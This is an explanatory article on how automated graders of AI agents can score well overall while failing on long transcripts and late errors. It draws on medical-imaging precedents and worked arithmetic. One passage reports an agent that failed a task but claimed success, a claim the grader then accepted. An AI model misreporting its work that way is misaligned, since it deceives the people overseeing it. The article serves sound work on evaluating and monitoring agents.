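# Hidden stratification in automated graders: how overall accuracy can conceal failure on long transcripts and late errors

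## What is hidden stratification, and what does a grader's agreement score report?

An automated grader is a model that scores or labels the output of another model. Many graders are large language models (LLMs) that receive a rubric in their prompt and return a verdict, an arrangement researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Others are reward models, which developers train to return a numerical score and then use to train other systems. Developers rely on graders because AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, produce more text than people can read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of an evaluation with 400 attempts at computer-security puzzles, each of which could run to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces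 of words). The full record of one attempt, called a transcript, contains the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its actions, the tool results and the replies, divided into steps.

Hidden stratification occurs when a model's accuracy on unlabelled subsets of the data differs from its overall accuracy. A slice is a subset of transcripts that share a property, such as being longer than 100 steps. A cell is a slice defined by several properties at once, such as long coding transcripts with an error in the last third. If most transcripts in a sample are short, a grader that is right about nearly all of them will have high overall accuracy even if it is wrong about many of the long ones.

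### How developers check a grader

A grader's agreement score is how often its labels match human labels on the same sample of transcripts. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a mobile phone, reports a typical one. Its developers split 100 sampled transcripts evenly between two annotators, and the grader's verdict on task success matched the human verdict 97.0% of the time. The score doesn't show whether the three mismatches were the longest runs in the sample.

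Common software follows the same pattern. Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for transcript analysis that AISI built with Meridian Labs. The user supplies a file of transcript identifiers and correct answers, and the program displays the percentage of the grader's answers that match. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the manual page for this feature, describes such a set of correct answers as "a rough heuristic" for the effect of changes to a prompt.

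The human labels are also uncertain. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends a single annotator for objective questions (did the agent write valid code?) and suggests several for matters of judgement (was this output harmful?). Even experts differ on whether an agent completed its task. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of transcripts on average. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) found the same rate of agreement between two annotators of web-agent runs. A grader that reaches 86% is therefore not far below the rate at which people agree with each other.

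### What the scores measure

*MM-ToolSandBox* contains enough detail to work through each measure. Three experts labelled 100 transcripts as pass or fail, and the majority vote served as the reference. The grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled the same 100. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Grader: fail | Grader: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: fail | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| Experts: pass | 12 | 32 | 44 |

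Agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the human reference give the same label. Here it is 54 + 32 out of 100, or 86%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for the matches that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the experts and the grader kept their own pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. The experts passed 44% of the transcripts and the grader 34%, so $p_e$ = 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.66 = 0.519, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) = 0.709. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

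Sensitivity is the share of truly faulty transcripts that the grader flags: 54 of 56, or 96%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound transcripts that it flags: 12 of 44, or 27%. (In *MM-ToolSandBox* itself "positive" means pass, so the false-positive rate printed there, 0.036, refers to the two failed runs that the grader let through.)

A grader can miss more faults than another and still score higher on both agreement and kappa. *MM-ToolSandBox* also tried Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B as a grader on the same transcripts. It scored slightly higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet on both measures, with 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.741. But it passed about 10 of the 56 failed runs, where Claude had passed 2, so its sensitivity was only 82%. Its overall scores were higher because it rejected about 3 sound transcripts instead of 12. Claude would be the better choice for catching faults, despite its lower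 agreement.

Kappa helps most when one label is much more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an automatic check of whether an agent's answer rests on its tool results with an LLM grader's verdict on the same question. Over 1,917 transcripts, the two agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. The check marked 20.9% of answers as grounded and the grader marked 6.4%, and random verdicts at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. But kappa can also be low for a rare label even when raters hardly ever disagree. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), raters who looked for unnecessary tool use agreed on 95% of cases, with a kappa of 0.23. Like plain agreement, a kappa computed over the whole sample doesn't show which slice the mistakes fall in.

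All these measures concern detection, which means deciding whether a transcript contains an error. Localisation means naming the step at which the error occurred. Suppose a coding agent overwrites a configuration file at step 83 of a 120-step run, never restores it, and the task fails. A grader that labels the run "faulty" but points to step 40 has detected the error but not localised it.

In this example, the first error, meaning the earliest step labelled wrong, is step 15. The root-cause step is the earliest step with an error that decided the failure and was never repaired, which is step 83. Error position can be a count from the start (step 83), a count from the end (37 steps before the last) or a fraction of the transcript (0.69). An error can be late on one of these scales but not on another. For example, step 83 of a 1,000-step transcript is in the first tenth.

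### The origin in medical imaging

The term "hidden stratification" comes from work on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually and clinically distinct diseases, and that the larger subsets can dominate an overall measure. Epidemiologists already knew a similar problem as "spectrum effects". A longer version by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), under the same title, added controlled experiments.

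Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. The classifier was a neural network, and the data came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that it disproportionately missed pneumothoraces without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

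The study reports AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased film higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with earlier published results, but it was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. With the threshold set so that the network labeled half of the films without pneumothorax as clear, it missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without.

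The overall figure of 0.87 looked acceptable because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. Patients with drains were already being treated and were in little danger from the condition, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. The classifier was weakest on the patients for whom a detector would be most useful, and a hospital that saw only the overall figure would not have known this.

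In a second case, a network that detected hip fractures had a sensitivity of 0.981 over 643 fractures. On the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle, its sensitivity was 0.900, a miss rate about five times as high. The authors report the difference as statistically significant, though it rests on roughly four missed fractures among the 38. The AUCs for the same subsets did not differ significantly, so whether a gap is visible depends partly on the measure used.

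Such gaps can be avoided. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a later commercial network on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and its performance was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup they examined, including the one defined by drains. By then, however, they knew which subgroups to examine. The original study also compared three methods for finding unlabelled subgroups. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subset separately and to keep the metadata that identifies it.

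### Four conditions, and how transcripts could meet them

LLM graders can also be weak on particular subsets. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a grader that passed an aggregate test over 485 tasks, but on one subset, "Precise IF", only 58 of its 154 verdicts clearly matched the reference preference. Most of the others were neutral. The paper gives no confidence interval for this figure, and the subset is defined by task type, not by transcript length or error position. So far, the argument about long transcripts and late errors is an analogy with X-rays, and only measurements on graders can confirm or refute it.

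Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give four conditions under which a subset is likely to suffer: low prevalence, poor labels, subtle features and spurious cues.

Low prevalence means the subset is rare. To isolate its effect, the 2020 study removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data of an image classifier. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by 4. Long transcripts could be similarly rare, and long transcripts with a late error even rarer. The analogy is loose, however, because the X-ray networks learned their task from the dataset in question, whereas a general-purpose LLM often becomes a grader through a prompt alone. For such a grader, rarity in the validation sample may matter more than rarity in training. Rarity also does not always cause poor accuracy. In a third X-ray dataset, metal implants made up only 11%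 of the abnormal films, but the network found them more reliably than anything else.

The second condition is poor labels. In that same dataset, the original labels identified only 60% of the degenerative joint disease cases, and the network's AUC on them was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. People who read a very long transcript may likewise overlook an error or disagree about it. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of LLM agents, four experts were asked to identify fabricated values in long transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.398, the lowest of the four dimensions they labelled. The automated grader still matched their majority vote with a kappa of 0.707, so the combined labels of several noisy annotators may be a usable reference.

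Subtle features make the evidence for the right answer hard to see, as in the subtle hip fractures. A late error may be one wrong value among a hundred correct steps, and an early one may spread through everything after it without a visible break. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two passes of LLM grading over 600 outputs. The passes agreed on 90.3% of the outputs in the "no failure" category and on none of those in which a single early error silently propagates. The second figure is based on few cases, since the four largest categories account for 540 of the 600 outputs, and it measures agreement between graders, not accuracy.

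A spurious cue is a feature that tends to accompany the right answer without being the reason for it, like the chest drain. The closest equivalent in a transcript is the agent's own claim of success. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked for a search filter. The agent failed several times, then said it had applied the filter, and the grader repeated the claim and marked the run successful. The study tested 12 LLM graders, all using models from early 2025 or earlier. None reached 70% precision, so experts rejected more than 30% of the runs that each grader marked successful. A long transcript may make the problem worse, because a confident closing summary is much easier to read than the hundred steps that contradict it. *MM-ToolSandBox* instructs its grader to trust tool results and the state of the database over the agent's claims about its own work.

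## How can overall agreement stay high while one slice fails?

A grader's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the slices, weighted by their size. (Accuracy here means agreement with the human reference, on the assumption that the reference is right.) If slice $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the transcripts, and the grader is right about a share $a_i$ of those, then overall accuracy is

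$$A = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

A slice with 3% of the transcripts can therefore lower $A$ by at most three percentage points, even if the grader gets every transcript in it wrong.

### How badly a slice can do

To find the worst slice accuracy that is compatible with a given overall figure, assume that the grader makes no mistakes outside the slice. All its mistakes, which are a share $1 - A$ of the sample, then fall inside a slice of share $w$, and the error rate there is $(1 - A)/w$. Any mistake elsewhere would leave fewer for the slice. So the slice's accuracy $a$ satisfies

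$$a \ge 1 - \frac{1 - A}{w}$$

If $w$ is no larger than $1 - A$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the formula doesn't guarantee any accuracy above zero. The table gives the guaranteed accuracy for some common values.

| Overall accuracy | Slice is 50% of sample | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 0% |

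An overall accuracy of 95% is thus compatible with total failure on any slice that makes up 5% of the sample. The same formula gives the smallest slice on which overall accuracy guarantees a chosen minimum. If a developer wants at least 80% accuracy on every slice, 95% overall guarantees it only for slices that make up a quarter of the sample or more.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines worst-case performance as the highest average loss over all subpopulations above a chosen size, where loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The bound above follows as a special case. If losses are never negative, the average loss on a slice can't exceed the overall average loss divided by the slice's share. The paper's estimate is usually tighter because it considers only slices that depend on attributes the developer has named.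 If the attribute is prompt length, which the paper mentions as a possibility, mistakes unrelated to length can't all fall in the slice of long prompts, so the worst case is less bad than the simple bound allows.

### An example with 1,000 transcripts

In a hypothetical example, a developer validates a grader on 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which are long. Thirty of the long ones contain an error, always late in the transcript.

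| Slice | Transcripts | Graded correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sound | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Short, faulty | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| Long, sound | 70 | 67 | 96% |
| Long, late error | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 937 | 93.7% |

Overall agreement is the weighted sum, 0.588 + 0.276 + 0.067 + 0.006 = 0.937. Kappa also depends on chance agreement. Of the 1,000 transcripts, the humans call 330 faulty and the grader flags 297, of which 282 (276 + 6) are faulty and 15 (12 + 3) are sound. Chance agreement is therefore 0.33 × 0.297 + 0.67 × 0.703 = 0.569. This gives a kappa of (0.937 − 0.569) / (1 − 0.569) = 0.85, which would satisfy most developers.

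The grader is right on 96% of the 900 short transcripts, with a kappa of 0.91, but on only 73% of the 100 long ones, with a kappa of about 0.20. That 73% is only slightly better than the 70% a grader would score by passing every long transcript without reading it.

But the 73% combines 96% accuracy on sound long transcripts with 20% on faulty ones, where the grader misses 24 of the 30 errors. A developer who splits the results only by length can't see this difference and might conclude that the grader is moderately unreliable on long transcripts in general. Splitting only by human label doesn't reveal the problem either, since the grader catches 282 of all 330 faulty transcripts, a sensitivity of 85%. The 20% appears only when the developer splits by both length and label. Li and colleagues show the same effect in real data, with a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin.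 Its error differed between patient groups far more when they combined age and race than when they looked at each separately.

The worst cell also has little influence on the overall scores. Agreement would be 93.1% and kappa 0.84 if the grader missed all 30 late errors, compared with 96.1% and 0.91 if it caught them all. A developer trying to raise the overall score would have no reason to start with the late errors, because the grader also makes 24 mistakes on short faulty transcripts, and correcting those would raise agreement just as much.

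The weights in the sum come from the validation sample, and deployed transcripts may have a different mix. Suppose half of the deployed transcripts are long, with the same proportions of sound and faulty runs inside each length group as before. Accuracy becomes 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 84.5%, and sensitivity falls from 85% to 58%, even though the grader and its accuracy on every slice are unchanged. This can easily happen if a developer validates a grader on last year's agents and then uses it on newer ones that work for longer.

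### Cases from published studies

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a large failure of this kind on the slice of feedback that was invalid. They asked 14 LLMs to check feedback that other LLMs had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the LLMs that wrote it. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

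Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the weighted sum for a grader at those two limits is 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 91%. A grader that accepted everything would score 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its overall accuracy by the same arithmetic is about 82%, so a developer who chose by overall accuracy would prefer the grader that accepts everything. A majority vote among all 14 graders still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

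*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* reports enough counts to break down its overall passing result. The data came from RewardBench 2, a public collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. The grader, a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B run on a local machine, judged 485 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 970 verdicts. Under a strict rubric, it had to declare a tie unless one answer was materially better, and the study counted ties as misses. The grader picked the preferred answer in 773 verdicts, or 79.7%. This met the passing requirement that the lower confidence bound on the share be at least 75%.

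On the Precise IF subset, which covers precise instruction following, the grader picked the preferred answer in 58 of 154 verdicts (37.7%), two for each of 77 pairs. On the other five subsets together, it did so in 715 of 816 verdicts (87.6%). Overall agreement was still 79.7% because Precise IF makes up only 15.9% of the sample. The grader missed 197 verdicts in total, so it could have missed all 154 on Precise IF and had the same overall score, with 43 misses elsewhere. Giving the six subsets equal weight doesn't help, because that average is 81.7%, slightly higher than the pooled one.

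The strict rubric accounts for part of the shortfall. With a "neutral" rubric that simply asked for the better answer, the grader picked the preferred answer in 91 of the 154 verdicts. The paper gives no interval for the subset. Two verdicts on the same pair aren't independent, so we can treat the 77 pairs as the sample, which gives a rough 95% interval of 27% to 49% for the strict figure. The weakness on this subset is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the result covers only one grader and prompts of at most 2,646 tokens, far shorter than a long agent transcript.

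Pooling can also make a narrow fault look like a general one. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B compared pairs of identical answers and should have declared a tie every time, but it preferred one answer in 80 of 120 trials. In all 80, the answers were empty or contained only spaces. On the 40 pairs with ordinary text, the grader always declared a tie.

Agreement on many slices differs only mildly from the overall figure. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs comply with research integrity norms, two graders agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. Their agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, on prompts that requested misconduct covertly. The human annotators also agreed least on these prompts, so some of the drop probably comes from harder cases.

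### Kappa, AUC and held-out loss are averages too

Kappa helps when one label is rare, so it can expose a failing slice that coincides with a rare label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader agreed with the authors about whether a description was faithful on 102 of 105 responses. Its kappa was 0 because it labelled every response faithful and missed all three that were not.

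In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), two graders had similar agreement with human labels but very different kappas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human label on 125 of 130 items (kappa 0.69), and GPT-5 matched it on 122 (kappa 0.18). Humans answered something other than "yes" on only eight items, of which Claude matched six and GPT-5 matched one. Eight items are too few to estimate either grader's accuracy on the rare label precisely, but they are enough to show that GPT-5's 93.8% overall agreement was no evidence of accuracy on that label.

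Kappa is much less useful when the failing slice lies inside a common label. In the invented example a third of all transcripts are faulty, and the grader handles most of them well because most of them are short. The kappa formula can be rearranged as

$$1 - \kappa = \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

which is the overall error rate divided by the error rate expected from chance. Both rates are averages over the whole sample. A missed error in a long transcript raises $1 - p_o$ by the same amount as a missed error in a short one.

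Agreement and kappa can be far apart on benchmarks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM graders on three benchmarks of answer pairs and gathered about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons with expert labels, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, with 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench.

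The paper attributes the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third because there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). That can't be the full explanation, because 85% raw agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78. The paper reports 0.48, which would require chance agreement of 71%.

A more likely cause is that the two measures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out every pair that the human experts called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are ties, and a grader never answers "tie" but is right about 85% of the other pairs. Its agreement is 85% without the ties and 64% over all pairs. Its kappa over all pairs is 0.42, which is within the range Norman and colleagues found. If this is right, much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa comes from the ties, a slice that raw agreement omits.

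The RewardBench figures fit the simple account better. There are only two labels and the order of the answers is random, so chance agreement is about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement would imply a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898.

For a grader that returns scores, AUC (the measure in the X-ray studies) averages how well the grader ranks each pair of one faulty and one sound transcript. The invented sample contains 330 × 670 = 221,100 such pairs. Only 30 × 70 = 2,100 of them, less than 1%, pair a long transcript that has a late error with a long sound one. A grader could rank every short faulty transcript correctly against the sound ones, rank the long faulty ones at chance, and still have an AUC of 0.955.

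Developers of reward models often track held-out loss, the average penalty on examples kept out of training. The penalty is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to check function calls, the structured requests with which an LLM operates a tool. The reward model's loss, averaged over individual steps, was 0.0286. A model that assigned a probability of 0.5 to every label would have a loss of 0.693. By the bound for losses, the reward model could therefore be no better than a coin toss on a slice of up to 0.0286 / 0.693 = 4.1% of the steps. The test set had 569,977 steps, so such a slice could contain more than 23,000 of them. There is no sign that one exists, but the average loss can't rule it out.

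### Counting steps or transcripts

The weights also depend on what the developer counts as one item. For graders that label each step of a transcript as correct or wrong, *SCOPE* (2026), a method for training agents, defines three measures. Micro-F1 pools the steps of all transcripts and combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong steps that the grader flags). Macro-F1 calculates the same score for each transcript and averages the results. Exact match is the share of transcripts in which the grader flags every wrong step and no others.

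When a developer pools steps, a late error counts for very little. Take another invented sample, with 100 transcripts of 100 steps each, of which 80 are sound. In the other 20 the agent makes an error at step 95 and builds on it until the end, so the last six steps are wrong. A grader that marks every step correct is right about 9,880 of the 10,000 steps, which is 98.8%. Yet it has missed every faulty transcript, so its accuracy per transcript is 80% and its sensitivity is zero. If the same error came at step 5 and spoiled the 96 steps from there on, the same grader's step accuracy would be 80.8%. A missed early error therefore costs 16 times as much as a missed late one. (If annotators mark only the step where the error occurs, both cases give 99.8%.)

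Real errors do spread in roughly this way, though not to every later step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed human labels for each step of agents' runs in software engineering and computer use. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. An early error can therefore lead to more wrong steps than a late one, because more steps follow it.

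Pooling steps gives long transcripts more weight than counting whole transcripts would. If the short transcripts in the first example had 10 steps each and the long ones 150, the long ones would be 10% of the transcripts but 62.5% of the steps. But most of that extra weight goes to correct steps, which a grader that tends to approve everything gets right.

One correction is to measure accuracy separately on correct steps and wrong steps, then average the two. Rahman and colleagues considered and rejected this average as a reward for training their own grader. A grader that marks every step correct scores 1 on the correct steps and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, and they argue that this strategy is hard to beat when nearly all steps are correct. They multiplied the two accuracies instead, so that a grader that catches no wrong steps scores 0. They also added a smaller reward for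 the right verdict on the whole run, because a product of zero gives a model nothing to learn from at the start of training.

The TRAVERSE benchmark tests graders on 1,423 whole runs, with 44,341 steps in total, and requires them to identify the first error. The best of six leading models did so in 26.8% of the faulty software-engineering runs and 32.3% of the faulty computer-use runs. The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed at all, although each either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many faulty ones.

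Step accuracy can be lower than accuracy on whole responses. The reward model of Lin and colleagues correctly judged 99.11% of steps and 99.38% of whole function-call responses. These responses had fewer than nine labelled steps on average, and the model judged each complete response separately, so its overall verdict could still be correct when it misjudged a step. Step accuracy can also be a fair guide to which grader is better overall, since graders that scored higher on steps in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) generally did better on whole transcripts too.

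Measured accuracy depends as much on what the grader has to identify as on the choice of unit. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) evaluates graders on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, in which the grader has to name the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of runs but the right step in only 6.90%. Runs in that part averaged 5.7 agents, so a random guess would name the right agent nearly a fifth of the time.

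## How far does grader accuracy fall on long transcripts?

Graders are usually less accurate on longer transcripts, but the size of the fall depends on the task. Researchers have measured the fall for preference (choosing the better of two answers), detection and localisation. On agent transcripts, published falls range from about 4 percentage points for labelling individual steps to about 35 points for naming the step that caused a failure.

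On some of these tasks, random guessing also becomes less accurate as transcripts get longer. A grader that guesses between two answers is right half the time at any length, but one that names a step at random is right one time in eight on an 8-step run and one time in a hundred on a 100-step run. An exact-step accuracy of 17% therefore takes far more skill on runs of about 100 steps than on runs of six.

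Researchers also define "long" very differently. In one study, a run of fewer than eight steps can count as long, while in others the longest group starts at 33 steps or 12,000 tokens.

### Choosing the better of two answers

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can still choose the better answer when they have to check it against a long text. Its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has 1,900 items, each with a question, a long context and candidate answers. The grader picks the better of two answers in 1,000 items and ranks two to four answers in the other 900. The contexts are mostly documents, code and worked examples. They are as long as many agent transcripts but lack the tool calls and failed attempts of a real agent run.

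The reference labels come from automatic scores, not from people. The researchers scored each answer against a known correct one and treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. In half of the pairs, the same model wrote both answers but did worse on one because the researchers had cut its context or added irrelevant text.

In a first experiment, Tang and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs. Two are general-purpose LLMs (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B), and two are LLMs trained as graders (Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B). The tasks were questions about a single document and reasoning over synthetic text. The researchers divided the pairs into seven length intervals up to 128,000 tokens, with 150 pairs in each.

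Below 1,000 tokens most of the models did well, and Skywork-Critic was almost 100% accurate on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four were below 50%, and their accuracy fluctuated without recovering as length increased to 128,000 tokens. At that length only Skywork-Critic was slightly above 50%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task. Model size made little difference on long contexts, where Qwen3-8B did nearly as well as the two models with 70 billion parameters.

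The sharp drop at 4,000 tokens is less general than this experiment suggests. Tang and colleagues also compared twelve existing models on pairs from all seven of the benchmark's tasks, and nine of them scored above 50% at 4,000 tokens. The average for the twelve fell from 57% at 4,000 tokens to 34% at 128,000, but the models varied widely. The table gives percentage scores for six of them, along with their scores on RewardBench, a standard test with short contexts.

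| Model | RewardBench | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4 | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
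| Gemma-2-27B | 80.9 | 44.0 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These models score within about 8 points of each other on RewardBench, but their accuracy at 128,000 tokens ranges from 0% to 81%. A developer who validated them only on RewardBench would not see this gap and would choose Skywork-Critic, which scores below 50% on the longest contexts.

### Scores below chance

Poor judgement alone can't explain a score of 0%, because a grader would have to distinguish the better answer from the worse one to choose the worse one every time. More likely, the grader's output contained no usable verdict, which the benchmark counts as a miss.

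We can estimate how common this must have been. Suppose a share $u$ of the outputs has no usable verdict, and the grader is right about a share $q$ of the rest. Its score is then $s = (1-u)q$. If it does at least as well as guessing on the rest, $q$ is 0.5 or more, and so

$$u \ge 1 - 2s$$

Hermes 3 70B, another of the twelve models, scored 9.6% at 128,000 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.5%. On this assumption, at least 81% of the outputs from Hermes and at least 27% of those from Llama were unusable.

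Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found that, on long inputs, graders often ignored the required format or gave verdicts unrelated to the context. In other cases, the explanation favoured one answer and the verdict named the other. Gemma 2 scored zero in every group from 16,000 tokens up because it accepts only about 8,000 tokens.

A developer needs human-labelled transcripts to find wrong verdicts, but not to count missing ones. The two failures therefore need separate counts, which a single accuracy figure doesn't give.

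The high scores at 128,000 tokens are also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9% at 4,000 tokens to 80.9% at 128,000, where Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.8% and two graders that Tang and colleagues trained both scored 80.9%. Such close scores would be a strange coincidence if each grader judged every pair on its merits. The graders may instead have all tended to pick the answer in the same position, which happened to be the better one in about 81% of the pairs. Counting the positions would show whether they did. The mix of tasks also changes with length (no safety item has a context above 16,000 tokens, for example), so the table's columns differ in more than length.

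### Can training fix it?

A longer context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once, did not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues extended the window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a reward model, from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 in two standard ways: YaRN, which rescales how the model represents the positions of words, and further training on long examples. Both methods improved accuracy somewhat on long contexts but lowered it considerably on RewardBench. At 128,000 tokens, the extended models also showed a strong bias linked to length.

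The researchers then designed a two-stage training method of their own. In the first stage, they pick out the passages that matter for a verdict and have a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. They then put the irrelevant text back and train the grader to give the same verdict on the full context. Ordinary short examples in the training data help preserve the grader's accuracy on short contexts. In the second stage, several strong models score each answer, and the grader learns to favour verdicts that match their explanations.

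This raised Con-J's average across the six length groups from 30.7% to 58.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 38.4% to 62.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 61.1%. Con-J's RewardBench score hardly changed (84.4% before, 84.3% after), while Qwen3-8B's fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

These gains look smaller when compared with random guessing, which would score 50%. The four models that went through both stages scored between 48% and 65% at lengths of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore come from usable verdicts replacing unusable ones, with only a modest gain in judgement.

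A result for discriminative reward models fits this explanation. These models return only a number, so they can't produce an unreadable verdict, and training two of them on the same kind of data improved them by only about 2 points. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the small gain to the two models already being accurate and the amount of long training data being modest.

### Labelling steps and finding the first error

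*AgentProcessBench* covers detection and localisation in real agent transcripts. It contains 1,000 transcripts by five agents, with 250 from each of four sources: HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (web research), BFCL (function calls) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations). Two human experts separately labelled each transcript, marking every agent step (8,509 in total) as correct, neutral or wrong. After an error, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps (kappa 0.767) and settled the rest by discussion.

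The developers then had 20 LLMs label the same steps. Step accuracy is the share of all steps, pooled across transcripts, on which the LLM and the experts gave the same label. First-error accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the LLM's earliest "wrong" label was on the same step as the experts'. A transcript also counted as correct if neither the LLM nor the experts found an error, so first-error accuracy mixes detection with localisation.

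Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning switched on, had the best averages, 81.6% on steps and 65.8% on first errors. In a breakdown of their mistakes, it and the best open model both labelled steps correct too often. The developers also say that graders commonly overlook small factual errors in long texts.

Every grader did worse on the longest quarter of transcripts from each source. Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Every grader's fall in first-error accuracy was larger than the sampling error in that measure, which is roughly 6 points either way for the approximately 250 transcripts in the longest quarter.

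If these falls are relative to accuracy on the whole benchmark, they understate the gap between long and short transcripts, because the overall figure includes the long ones. By the weighted sum from the previous section, a grader that scores 21.7 points below its overall accuracy on a quarter of the transcripts scores 29 points below its accuracy on the rest. The smallest fall, 10.8 points, corresponds to a gap of about 14 points.

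Larger commercial models generally lost less than small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost a lot with reasoning switched off but stayed fairly stable with it on. Even so, every grader lost at least 3.8 points on steps and 10.8 on first errors. The developers report this contrast between reasoning on and off on long transcripts for only one model. Over the full benchmark, reasoning raised average first-error accuracy for most models they tested both ways, but GPT-5.2 scored 57.5% with reasoning and 58.3% without.

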